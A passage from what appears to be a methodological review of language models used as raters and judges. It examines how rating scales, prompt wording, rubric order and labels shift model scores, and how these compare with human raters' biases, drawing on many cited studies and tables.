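| Rater | Drawings with a human score of 0–3 that it flagged | Drawings with a human score of 4–5 that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized vision model | 91% | 15% |
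| GPT-5 | 88% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 55% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 96% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 72% |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 have similar average errors (0.67 and 0.75 points), but using GPT-5.4's ratings would send almost three times as many people with good drawings for further tests.

### Baseball fans' explanations of their own ratings

*LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* and its sequel *The signal is the ceiling*, both from a company testing its own platform, used a different kind of human reference, ratings given by the people who wrote the text. Fans of five American baseball teams rated their day at the game from 0 to 10 and then explained their rating. GPT-4.1 read only the explanation and estimated the rating, so its task was to recover the fan's number rather than form its own opinion of the text.

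Over about 10,000 responses, the estimates had a correlation of 0.82 with the fans' ratings but were 0.96 points too low on average. A revised prompt, which told the model not to penalize minor complaints too heavily, reduced the gap to 0.83 points. With that prompt, GPT-5.2's estimates were 1.09 points too low and GPT-4.1-mini's were 1.18. The large misses were mostly underestimates. For example, GPT-4.1 estimated a 3 for a fan who gave the day a 10 but wrote about waiting two hours for a promotional jersey and being turned away.

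GPT-4.1's estimates of fans' ratings were more spread out than the ratings themselves, although *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* describes the estimates as compressed. The paper's published counts and average errors at each rating imply a standard deviation of about 2.9 for the estimates and 2.6 for the fans' ratings. When GPT-4.1 estimated a 10, the fans' average rating was 9.9, but when it estimated a 6, their average was 7.4. GPT-4.1 widened the spread by giving low estimates to fans who had complained about a day they basically enjoyed.

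GPT-4.1-mini also gave too few 10s, the highest rating on the scale. Among fans who gave a 10, it estimated a 10 for only 12 percent and a 9 for another 65 percent. GPT-4.1, given the same prompt and the same explanations, estimated a 10 for 68 percent of these fans. The explanations evidently contained enough to justify a 10, so the low estimates were due to the smaller model rather than the explanations.

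### How much good predictions should vary

Compressed ratings are not always a fault. A text rarely contains everything that determined a person's rating, and a careful predictor who lacks information should stay closer to the average. Let $Y$ be the human rating and $X$ the text. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is $E[Y \mid X]$, the average human rating of all texts like this one. The variance of the human ratings splits into two parts:

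$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid X]) + E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)]$$

The first part is the variance of the best predictions, and the second is what remains unknown after reading the text. If $R^2$ is the share of the variance that the text explains, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid X]) = R^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$$

If the text explains half the variance in human ratings, the predictions with the lowest RMSE have a standard deviation $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71, times that of the human ratings. Stretching them to the same standard deviation as the human ratings would make the two distributions more alike but raise the RMSE from 0.71 to 0.77 human standard deviations. A rater with incomplete information therefore can't both minimize the error and match the spread of human ratings.

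Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, provide a case where a model did almost exactly what this argument recommends. They used data from an earlier experiment in which online workers typed out the text in 100 hard-to-read images, spread over ten pages. GPT-5-mini saw a worker's result on one page and estimated the percentage correct over all ten. The prompt also stated that workers averaged 42.5 percent. The model's estimates followed a simple rule:

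$$\text{estimate} = 20.2 + 0.525 \times \text{percentage correct on the page}$$

GPT-5-mini moved each page result about halfway toward the average. It estimated about 67 percent for a worker with nine correct answers out of ten and about 25 percent for a worker with one, while a result of 42.5 percent would stay the same. These estimates are close to the best possible, because a single page is a noisy sample of a worker's performance. Comparing only the spread of the estimates with the spread of the page results would make the estimates look too compressed.

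The same reasoning applies to some essay scores. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) reports that 97 percent of the scores from 18 models were 2, 3 or 4, while human raters, whose scores ran from 1 to 6, gave those three scores to 85 percent of the essays. The median model's scores had 0.62 times the spread of the human scores, and the median correlation with the human scores was 0.53. The best linear rescaling of scores with that correlation would have 0.53 times the human spread, so by this standard the typical model spread its scores slightly too widely.

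Missing information could also explain GPT-5's errors on the best clock drawings. A rater who can't tell the 4s from the 5s will give many of the 5s a 4. But the prompt for these drawings gave no average to move toward, so this shows only that errors toward the middle of the scale could be reasonable, not how the model made them.

Missing information doesn't explain ratings that are too high or too low on average, because the best predictions from incomplete information still have the same mean as the human ratings. *The signal is the ceiling* attributes part of the one-point gap in the fans' ratings to what the text leaves out, because people write about annoyances that they have already forgiven in their rating. That may well be true, but a reader who knew this habit would guess higher. GPT-4.1's estimates were too low because they didn't allow for the usual relation between complaints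 and ratings among fans in general. In the essay scores, the direction of the error also depended on the model. The average error ranged from 0.49 points too low to 0.28 too high, and two DeepSeek models from the same generation differed by about a third of a point.

Missing information can't explain DeepSeek's ratings of conference papers either. If those ratings were the best predictions of human ratings, the papers it gave an 8 would average 8 with human reviewers. DeepSeek gave an 8 or higher to 59 percent of the papers, but even the highest 59 percent of all human ratings average only 6.4. It gave a 1 or a 2 to 15 percent of the papers, while the lowest 15 percent of human ratings average 2.8. Uncertainty pulls the best predictions closer together, so it can't produce two peaks further apart than the human ratings allow.

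Skipped numbers are also hard to explain in this way. GPT-4.1-mini rarely gave a 10 to texts that another model had good reason to rate 10. GPT-5-mini gave 56.5 percent of the online workers the middle rating on a five-point scale with labels such as "Meets Expectations". When the five points instead stood for fifths of the workers, from the worst 20 percent to the best, this cluster disappeared. The model had the same information about each worker both times, so the cluster must have come from the way the scale defined its numbers.

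### The habits of human raters

All of these comparisons use human ratings as the standard, but human raters distort scales too. Rilke and Sliwka collected the distributions of performance ratings from published studies of companies with five-point scales. Managers gave most employees the middle rating or the one above it and hardly ever used the two lowest. Researchers call the preference for high ratings "leniency bias" and the clustering around the middle "centrality bias" or "central tendency".

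GPT-5-mini's ratings show a similar pattern. Rilke and Sliwka asked it to rate the 2024 performance of the chief executive of every company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The prompt contained only the executive's name, the company and the scale, so the model could rely only on what it had learned in training. It rated about 60 percent of the executives as meeting expectations and almost never gave the lowest rating. This distribution is close to that of real managers' ratings.

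The match is no evidence that the ratings are accurate. Most of these executives may have met expectations, but the labels don't determine what share of people should receive each rating. Rilke and Sliwka therefore repeated the exercise with a scale from 1 for the worst fifth of the group to 5 for the best fifth. Each rating should then have gone to 20 percent of the executives, but GPT-5-mini gave a 1 to 0.2 percent and a 2 to 3.4 percent. Its average rating was 3.57, whereas equal fifths would average 3. Rating five executives at a time raised the share of 1s only to 0.8 percent. Having little information about the executives could justify giving few extreme ratings, but not an average this far above 3.

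A second test used job applications that GPT-5-mini had written to five levels of quality. When another instance of the model rated them one at a time on the labeled scale, most of the worst applications received a 2 or a 3. When it rated five at a time on the scale of fifths, each level received close to 20 percent of the ratings. The model did much better here than with the executives, perhaps because it had texts to read. But the "true" quality of each application was only the level the prompt had requested, and the same model both wrote and judged the texts, so the result may not carry over to applications written by people.

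Comparing a model with flawed human ratings can be misleading, as the experiment with the online workers shows. In the original study, some human raters were told that their rating would determine the worker's bonus. For the same page result, they gave ratings 9.7 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100 than raters who weren't told about a bonus. Telling GPT-5-mini about the bonus made no difference to its ratings. Its estimates were also closer to the workers' true performance than the human ratings were, by about 9 points without a bonus and 13 points with one. Researchers who used the human ratings with a bonus as their reference would have concluded that the model was about ten points too harsh.

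A model that reproduces the distribution of human ratings almost exactly may still agree less with human raters than a model that doesn't. In the peer-review comparison, OpenReviewer's distribution was the closest to the human one. Its differences from the human shares, summed over all ten ratings, totaled 10 percentage points, compared with 21 for GPT-5. Yet adding GPT-5 to the panel of human reviewers raised the panel's agreement in eight of the ten sets of papers (five years at each conference), while adding OpenReviewer raised it in only three. The human reviewers disagreed so much with one another that the best predictions of individual reviewers' ratings would vary far less than the ratings themselves. A model whose ratings vary as much as the reviewers' therefore reproduces some of their disagreement as well as their judgments.

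## Experiments that change only the numbers on the scale

When Rilke and Sliwka changed GPT-5-mini's five-point scale for the online workers, they also changed what each number meant. Other researchers have isolated the scale more strictly: they keep the text, the model and the rest of the prompt the same, and change only the numbers from which the model can choose. To compare the results, they convert each rating $r$ on a scale from $a$ to $b$ to a score between 0 and 1:

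$$z = \frac{r - a}{b - a}$$

A 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 and a 7.5 on a scale from 0 to 10 both become 0.75 when converted to a scale from 0 to 1. If a rating depended only on the model's judgment of the text, its converted score would be the same on every scale, apart from rounding and chance variation between runs. Scale sensitivity is any change in the converted score beyond these two effects.

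### Sixteen scales for the same texts

In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee had five models from 2026 rate the political leaning of 1,700 news sentences, the sentiment of 5,000 movie reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. Each model rated every text on 16 scales, which differed in format (whole numbers only, or decimals too), range (3, 5, 11 or 21 whole numbers) and sign. Signed scales, such as −5 to 5, have 0 in the middle, and unsigned scales, such as 0 to 10, have no negative numbers.

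Jo, Kim and Hee then compared 40 pairs of scales that differed in only one of these features. For each pair, they calculated the average distance between a text's two converted scores. They also divided the converted scale into equal thirds, which for toxicity were "not toxic", "moderately toxic" and "extremely toxic", and counted the texts whose two scores fell in different thirds.

| Feature changed | Average change in score | Texts that changed category |
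|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Range | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Sign | 0.085 | 20.3% |

On average, changing one feature moved scores by about a tenth of the scale and put about one text in five into a different category. Only 8 to 10 percent of the movie reviews changed category, compared with 13 to 15 percent of the news sentences and 29 to 40 percent of the comments rated for toxicity.

Some of this movement is rounding. On a three-point scale with whole numbers, the only possible converted scores are 0, 0.5 and 1. If a model's judgments were spread evenly, rounding them to the nearest of these values would move scores by 0.125 on average and put 17 percent of texts in a different category. Changing the format of three-point scales moved scores only slightly more, by 0.146 on average. On 21-point scales, rounding would move scores by about 0.01 and change the category of fewer than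 2 percent of texts, but the actual movement was 0.078. At every scale length, 18 to 20 percent of texts changed category. Rounding may therefore explain most of the effect on the shortest scales but very little of it on the longest.

The comparisons also changed some of the words in the prompt. Longer whole-number scales came with more labels, such as "slightly" and "considerably", while scales with decimals had labels only for the ends and the middle. This may partly explain why changing the range moved 21.5 percent of texts to a different category on whole-number scales, but 14.9 percent on scales with decimals.

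More detailed criteria didn't make the scores steadier. In a second version of the prompt, a rubric split each quality into components (for toxicity: harassment, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats), and the model scored every component before giving a final score. Both measures of sensitivity stayed within 0.007 of their values without the rubric. This suggests that the scores moved because of how the model turns its judgment into a number, not because the criteria were vague. The test isn't decisive, because the model had to score the components on the same scale, which could have distorted those scores too.

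Longer reasoning helped a little. Jo and colleagues ran the three models with downloadable weights at their lowest, middle and highest reasoning levels. From the lowest level to the highest, the share of texts that changed category fell by 2.6 percentage points when the sign changed and by 1.1 points when the format changed. The share didn't fall when the range changed, and for one model, Qwen3.8 27B, it rose from 19.1 to 22.0 percent.

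### Negative numbers for qualities that start at zero

Unlike sentiment and political leaning, toxicity has no opposite, so a comment can't be less toxic than not toxic at all. The toxicity prompt asked for the lowest score if a comment showed none, which is −5 on a scale from −5 to 5. The results suggest that the models often treated 0 as "not toxic" instead.

Suppose a model finds a comment mildly toxic and gives it a 2. When ratings are converted to a range from 0 to 1, that 2 becomes 0.2 if the original scale ran from 0 to 10, which is in the lowest third, but 0.7 if it ran from −5 to 5, which is in the highest third. On the scales with decimals, the models placed 47 to 52 percent of the comments in the highest third when the scale was signed, but 12 to 22 percent when it was unsigned. Chance variation between runs can't explain such a large one-way shift, because it would move comments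 in both directions.

People can also answer differently when a scale includes negative numbers. In *Rating Scales*, Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991) asked 1,032 German adults how successful they had been in life. Both versions of the question had 11 points, from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful", but one numbered them from 0 to 10 and the other from −5 to 5. On the 0-to-10 version, 34 percent chose the midpoint or lower, compared with 13 percent on the −5-to-5 version. After both were converted to a 0-to-10 scale, the averages were 6.4 and 7.3, respectively.

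Schwarz and colleagues argue that the lower label, "not at all successful", meant a lack of success when it had a 0 beside it, but failure when it had a −5. A small follow-up supports this reading. Students learned that someone had rated their own health satisfaction second from the bottom of an 11-point scale, and had to guess how often that person had seen a doctor in the past month. They guessed 2.2 visits on average when that position was numbered −4 and 1.0 when it was numbered 1.

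In people, negative numbers can also push ratings down. In *Between two minds*, Bottoni and Aizpurua (2025) asked over 3,000 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain to rate the impact of climate change from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive". The signed scale produced lower averages. For the impact on people in the world, 82 percent chose a point below the middle on the signed scale, compared with 71 percent on the unsigned one. They suggest that respondents used negative numbers to signal how serious the problem was. Unlike success in life, the impact of climate change has two opposite poles, and most respondents chose the negative side. Negative numbers seem to push ratings up when the low end of the scale stands for the absence of something, but not in general.

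Schwarz and colleagues and Jo and colleagues both recommend scales without negative numbers for qualities that start at zero. The argument for this rests on what the numbers mean, not on agreement with the human labels, which the signed scales match better in one respect. 43 percent of the comments have human labels in the highest third, compared with 47 to 52 percent for ratings on the signed scales and 12 to 22 percent on the unsigned scales. But each label records the share of annotators who called a comment toxic, so a comment that everyone finds mildly toxic gets the highest possible label. The labels are therefore a poor standard for how toxic a comment is.

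### When the top of the scale is not a round number

In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 13 scales, some ordinary and some deliberately odd, and had 17 models judge answers written by themselves or by other models. In the main experiment, GPT-5-mini judged 2,284 of its own answers to mathematics, science and programming problems and to more open-ended requests. The prompt gave only the lowest and highest permitted scores, with no description of what any score meant. Kim and colleagues converted all scores to a 0–100 scale.

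The clearest case comes from an additional test of narrow ranges. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5-mini gave 79 percent of the answers a 5, which converts to 100. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, which it gave to 58.5 percent of the answers. That converts to 80:

$$\frac{7.0 - 6.2}{7.2 - 6.2} \times 100 = 80$$

The judge's scores probably don't simply reflect a lower assessment of the answers, because 7.0 was also the most common score on the scale from 6 to 7, where it was the maximum and converted to 100. The table compares several narrow ranges, with ordinary ratings from 0 to 100 as the reference.

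| Range | Most common score | Share of answers | Converts to | Ratings more than 10 points from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 to 7.0 | 7.0 | 77.9% | 100 | 16.0% |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 80 | 81.5% |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 90 | 59.2% |
| 1.3 to 2.04 | 2.04 | 53.1% | 100 | 12.1% |

An odd maximum distorts ratings little if the nearest preferred number is close to it. On the scale from 1.3 to 2.04, many answers received a 2.0 instead of a 2.04, but a 2.0 still converts to 95 out of 100. A wider scale helps for the same reason. When Kim and colleagues kept the minimum at 0.74 and raised the maximum from 1.48 to 15.74, the share of ratings more than 10 points from the reference fell from 16.0 to 9.6 percent. Rounding 1.48 down to 1.4 lowers the converted rating by 11 points, compared with less than half a point for rounding 15.74 down to 15.7.

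A preference for round numbers explains the cluster of ratings at 7.0 well, but not the one at 4.6, because 4.5 or 4.0 should then have been more common. The choice of 4.6, one step below the maximum, looks more like GPT-5's tendency to avoid the top score with the clock drawings. Kim and colleagues describe both 4.6 and 7.0 as salient values and leave the mechanism open.

Few researchers would ask for a rating between 6.2 and 7.2, so the results for the 13 main scales are more relevant in practice. On twelve of these scales, 14.2 percent of the ratings differed by more than 10 points from those on the remaining scale, 0 to 5, and 5.7 percent differed by more than 20. Differences above 10 points were more common on tasks that call for an overall assessment of quality (19.9 percent of ratings on average) than on tasks with a checkable answer (11.8 percent).

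Even the familiar scales gave somewhat different averages. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended requests, the average score was 97.4 on the scale from 0 to 5 but 93.3 on the scales from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. In a separate comparison of eight models' answers to these requests, GPT-5-mini scored 92.2 on the scale from 0 to 10, and the second-best model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 87.6. On the scale from 0 to 5, GPT-OSS-120B scored 91.1. Someone who compared that score with GPT-5-mini's 92.2 would see a gap of 1.1 points instead of 4.6.

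In this comparison, the eight models ranked in the same order on all six scales, both on Arena-Hard and on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The order held even though the scale from 0.74 to 1.48 lowered the average Arena-Hard score by 9.8 points. The rankings were based on averages over hundreds of answers, so many individual errors canceled out. The result is therefore more reassuring for ranking models than for ranking single texts.

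### Differences that would appear without a new scale

A model may give a different rating when it sees the same prompt again, and neither of the two large studies measured how often this happened. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the narrow-range experiments, provides such a baseline. Seven models rated the same texts twice on the same scale, as a control for a test that reverses the scale so that 1 is the best score. Even at a temperature of 0, the two ratings differed in 2 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the model and the texts.

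GPT-5-mini, the main judge in the narrow-range experiments, gave the same rating on a repeated run 64 to 83 percent of the time. The other 17 to 36 percent of its ratings moved by at least one point, though the scale hadn't changed. Those scales had five or ten points, so one point is more than 10 points out of 100 after conversion. The texts were different, so these figures can't be subtracted from those for changes of scale. But they are large enough that much of the disagreement between ordinary scales, such as 0 to 5 and 0 to 10, could be variation between runs.

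The same doubt applies to the average change of 0.10 in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, which sampled three of its five models at a temperature of 1. The paper's narrow margins of error account only for the choice of texts. Chance variation wouldn't explain the two strongest findings, that most of a judge's top scores turned into 80s and that the number of comments rated highly toxic multiplied on signed scales only.

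### Stronger judges and clearer instructions

*Same Judgment, Different Scores* compares the 17 judges on GPT-5-mini's right and wrong answers to science questions and competition mathematics problems. One measure is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The other is the share of ratings that differ by more than 10 points between the 0–5 and 0.74–1.48 scales. The table shows nine of the judges.

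| Judge | Probability of scoring a correct answer higher | Ratings that differ by more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 12.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.93 | 16.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.91 | 22.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.89 | 94.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 51.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.88 | 88.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.84 | 15.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 99.1% |

The best judges were fairly stable and the worst was the least stable, but among the other models the quality of judgment was only loosely related to stability. Although Llama 3.1 70B separated correct from wrong answers better than Qwen3 8B, nearly all of its ratings changed with the scale, while most of Qwen's did not. A model that ranks answers well may therefore still rate them differently when the scale changes.

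The study also tried two changes to the prompt. One listed every permitted score, for example 6.2, 6.3 and so on up to 7.2. The other told the judge to use the maximum for a perfect answer, the minimum for a completely wrong one and the scores in between for partly correct ones. The next table gives the share of GPT-5-mini's ratings on the 6.2 to 7.2 scale that differed by more than 10 points from its ratings on the 0 to 5 scale.

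| Task | Original prompt | List of scores | Maximum explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 63.3% | 25.8% | 14.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 83.5% | 67.0% | 22.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 93.7% | 81.1% | 28.6% |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 92.9% | 83.4% | 54.3% |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 97.1% | 93.7% | 71.6% |

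Adding one sentence to the prompt to explain the maximum nearly solved the problem for MATH-500, where the judge then gave 95 percent of the answers a 7.2. The judge could evidently produce the number 7.2 but had not been using it as the normal score for a correct answer. A fixed aversion to certain numbers is therefore an incomplete explanation.

The same sentence had much less effect on Arena-Hard, where only 24 percent of the answers received the maximum. Unlike a solution to a mathematics problem, which can be fully correct, an open-ended reply can almost always be improved, so a judge told to reserve the maximum for perfection may withhold it. The instruction works best where it is clear which texts deserve the top score, and this is not clear for most qualities that social scientists want to measure.

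The language of the prompt also mattered. GPT-5-mini judged the same English answers to Arena-Hard on two ranges, 0 to 5 and 0.74 to 1.48. When the instructions were in Korean, the share of ratings that differed by more than 10 points between the ranges rose from 28.8 to 53.8 percent.

### Is any scale best?

Comparing these scales can't establish which one is right. If a model's converted score for a comment is 0.2 on one scale and 0.7 on another, at least one of the scores depends on something other than the comment, but determining which is the better measure requires an outside standard.

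Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, used human ratings for this purpose. Twelve graduate students and six models rated 150 items from six collections, covering sentence similarity, toxicity, moral choices, summaries, truthfulness and chatbot replies. They rated every item on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with decimals allowed on all three. Li and colleagues then compared the students' average for each item with the models' average on the same scale.

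Their measure was the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between items:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

Like Krippendorff's alpha, it falls if raters use the scale differently, even if they put the items in the same order.

| Scale | Students and models | Among the students | Among the models |
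|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.953 | 0.947 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models agree best with people on a 0-to-5 scale. Other researchers have begun to rely on such results. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), for example, justifies its 0-to-5 scale by citing recent work that found this scale aligned best with human ratings.

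The evidence for such a rule is weak. The 0-to-5 scale leads the 0-to-100 scale by only 0.013, and changing the temperature can make a larger difference. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the 0-to-5 scale led by 0.084 at a temperature of 0.7 and trailed by 0.002 at a temperature of 1. The scale with the highest agreement also varied with the material. It was 0 to 10 for chatbot replies and 0 to 100 for sentence similarity.

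The students also changed scales, which may partly explain the poor result for the scale from 0 to 10. The models agreed with one another slightly better on this scale than on the other two. Among the six male students, however, agreement was 0.84 on this scale and about 0.90 on the others, while the six women were about equally consistent on all three. The men's ratings also agreed least with the models' on the scale from 0 to 10 (0.75). With so few raters, a handful of people using the scale differently could have lowered the overall figure.

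A scale with more numbers doesn't necessarily give finer ratings. In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2023) had models rate tweets by members of the US Congress from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right). GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with average human ratings. It could still have given multiples of 5 or 10 too often, because rounding evenly spread scores to the nearest 10 would leave a correlation of 0.995 with the originals. Such rounding matters more for telling similar texts apart, and GPT-4o's correlation with the human ratings was much lower within each party (0.68 for Democrats' tweets and 0.66 for Republicans').

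Allowing decimals has the same limitation. The scores in *Change the Number, Change the Answer* clustered at whole numbers and at the midpoint of the scale. Whole numbers fall at different relative positions on different scales, so if a model prefers them, its scores will cluster in different places after conversion to a common scale, even if its judgments don't change.

The kind of human label also affects which scale appears best, because a coarse scale suits coarse labels but loses information when the labels are fine. For movie reviews, whose labels are averages of 20 people's ratings, three-point scales with whole numbers had the lowest rank correlations with the labels (0.87 to 0.90, compared with up to 0.95 on other scales). For news sentences, whose labels are simply left, center or right, the three-point scales did best. Their average macro-F1, a measure of classification accuracy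 that weights each category equally, was 0.58, compared with 0.48 for 21-point scales.

The studies thus give reasons to avoid certain scales, such as signed ones for toxicity and narrow ones with an odd maximum, but no reason to prefer one ordinary scale for every task. Jo and colleagues advise researchers to check their main findings on at least one other scale. A correction for a model's favorite numbers would need the same check, because *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) reports that some models' favorite numbers change with the scale's range.

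## Experiments that change the wording, the labels or the model

A model's rating of a text can change even when the range of the scale stays the same. Researchers have shown this by reformatting or rewording the prompt, renaming the scores, reversing their meaning and giving the same prompt to different models. These experiments most directly test the effect of prompt wording, but they also provide evidence about token bias. If a model simply prefers the token "4", the preference should persist when the prompt is reworded and disappear when letters replace the numbers.

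### Layout, typos and survey questions

The early evidence was about accuracy. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of the prompts for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks: the spacing, capital letters, numbering style and punctuation after headings such as "Passage". The prompts included one or more worked examples. Across ten random layouts per task, the median accuracy gap between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap, for Meta's Llama 2 13B, was 76 points. A layout that suited one model often didn't suit another.

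Changing a question's wording affects both people's and language models' answers, but not always in the same way. In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave nine models questions from an American opinion survey. They tested five kinds of change known to sway people, such as reversing the answer options (people favor options near the top of a written list), and three kinds of typo that leave people's answers unchanged. No model followed the human pattern for all five changes, and typos significantly shifted the answers of every model. Among the Llama 2 models, the chat versions reacted less than the base versions to the changes that sway people, but more to the typos.

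### How much of this sensitivity remains

Newer models' results may change less when the prompt changes, and some of the variation in older studies may come from how researchers scored the answers. Sclar and colleagues mainly compared the probabilities a model gave the permitted answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 12 versions of each prompt and scored the answers in two ways. With probability scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the 12 versions. When another model marked its written answers right or wrong, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5.

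Individual answers varied more than these averages. People checked the answers to a sample of 300 questions, and for 27 percent of them, the answer was correct with some versions of the prompt and wrong with others.

This explanation doesn't apply well to ratings, because a reader can recognize two phrasings of the same answer, but 7 and 8 are different ratings. Researchers who calculate probability-weighted scores also rely on the kind of scoring that Hua and colleagues found fragile.

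Recent papers differ on how much small prompt changes affect models' answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research with language models, cites a study in which trivial changes, for example to option labels or the order of definitions, made models change their answers more than 70 percent of the time. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash score forecasters' explanations for 60 patterns of reasoning, and found that shuffling the patterns or asking for an extra sentence of description made little difference to the scores. However, the scores ran only from 0 to 2, so small shifts would be hard to detect.

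The effect of changing a prompt also depends on whether the new prompt carries the same information. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, compared paraphrased scoring prompts with prompts that lacked the examples and descriptions of the scale's levels. On the measure most sensitive to the prompt, removing the examples raised the scores of all six types of reviewer, by 0.054 to 0.170. Paraphrasing alone reversed the ranking of only one of the 15 pairs of reviewer types.

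### Fifty-eight ways to ask for the same rating

*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) reports a much larger test of wording. Google's Gemma 3 27B rated the research quality of 2,780 health and life science articles from their titles and abstracts, using the 1 to 4 scale of the UK's national research assessment. It rated every article ten times with each of 58 similar prompts. One researcher provided the reference scores, so they are a weak standard for any single article.

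Rewording the prompt did not stop Gemma from giving most articles the same score. In one typical set of ratings, it gave 95 percent of the articles a 3. Prompts that led to whole-number ratings never produced more than three different values, whether they told the model to "score", "rate", "grade" or "assess" the article. In more than 1.6 million requests, Gemma never gave a 1, though about 1 percent of the reference scores were 1s. When the prompt asked for the lowest score an article might get, the ratings fell, but their order also became less accurate.

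Allowing fractions had a much larger effect. When the prompt listed half points, 58 percent of the ratings in one set were 3 and 33 percent were 2.5. When it allowed any value in between, one set contained 17 different values, but 76 percent of the ratings were still 2.7, 3 or 3.2. These prompts changed the permitted answers as well as the wording, so they belong partly with the experiments on scales.

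The wording may still help explain why ratings cluster at 3. All 58 prompts came with the same longer instructions, which defined the four levels, and those definitions may favor a 3.

Wording had a clearer effect on how the models ranked the articles. Gemma's average rank correlation with the reference was 0.17 to 0.23 for whole-number prompts that included the phrase "based on the title and abstract", and 0.33 to 0.35 for most of those without it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini did best with the phrase. Over all 58 prompts, those that worked well for one of these two models tended to work badly for the other (a correlation of −0.68). The next table gives the rank correlations for the five models other than Gemma.

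| Model | Worst prompt | Best prompt | Average of all 58 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Magistral | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The last column may overstate the benefit of mixing prompts, because it compares an average of 58 ratings with single ratings. The test with Gemma was fairer, because it compared ten ratings from mixed prompts with ten from the same prompt. Apart from one set with many missing scores, mixing raised the average correlation by only 0.01 to 0.05. Much of the improvement in the table may therefore come from averaging more ratings rather than from varying the wording.

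### The order of the rubric, the labels and the reference answer

Small changes to a rubric can change many individual ratings while barely affecting the overall distribution. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five models rate chatbot responses from 1 to 5 with a rubric that described every score. They listed the scores from 5 down to 1 or in random order, or replaced the numbers with letters (E to A) or Roman numerals. In another test, they gave the model a reference answer and the score that answer deserved.

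The table shows the share of ratings that differed from the ordinary prompt's ratings on BiGGen Bench, a collection of 2,780 responses with a separate rubric for each task.

| Model | 5 down to 1 | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals | Reference answer scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 23% | 18% | 17% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 31% | 20% | 20% | 39% |
| Qwen3 32B | 29% | 26% | 25% | 29% | 38% |
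| Qwen3 8B | 46% | 35% | 31% | 33% | 36% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31% | 28% | 25% | 22% | 35% |

Most of the changes were small. With the descending rubric, for example, the GPT-4o ratings that changed moved by 1.2 points on average. Except for Qwen3 8B, changing the order or the labels had little effect on how often each model used each score, so the upward and downward moves must have largely canceled out. A researcher who compared only histograms of the scores would have missed nearly all of this instability.

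With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the responses a 5, and Mistral Small gave 4s more often than people did. These tendencies largely persisted when letters or Roman numerals replaced the digits. Token bias toward "4" can't by itself explain why Mistral Small's tendency persisted, because "4" was no longer one of the answers. The model may prefer the second-best level whatever its label, or it may happen to have similar preferences for "4", "B" and "iv".

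The score attached to a reference answer did change the distribution. When that score was between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen models tended to give the other responses similar scores. A reference answer with a 5 didn't pull the ratings toward 5 in this way. It altered more individual ratings than any change of order or labels for four of the five models, but it also brought the ratings closest to the human order. A changed rating is therefore not always a worse one. (A scored reference answer is a worked example, so this part of the experiment goes beyond zero-shot rating.)

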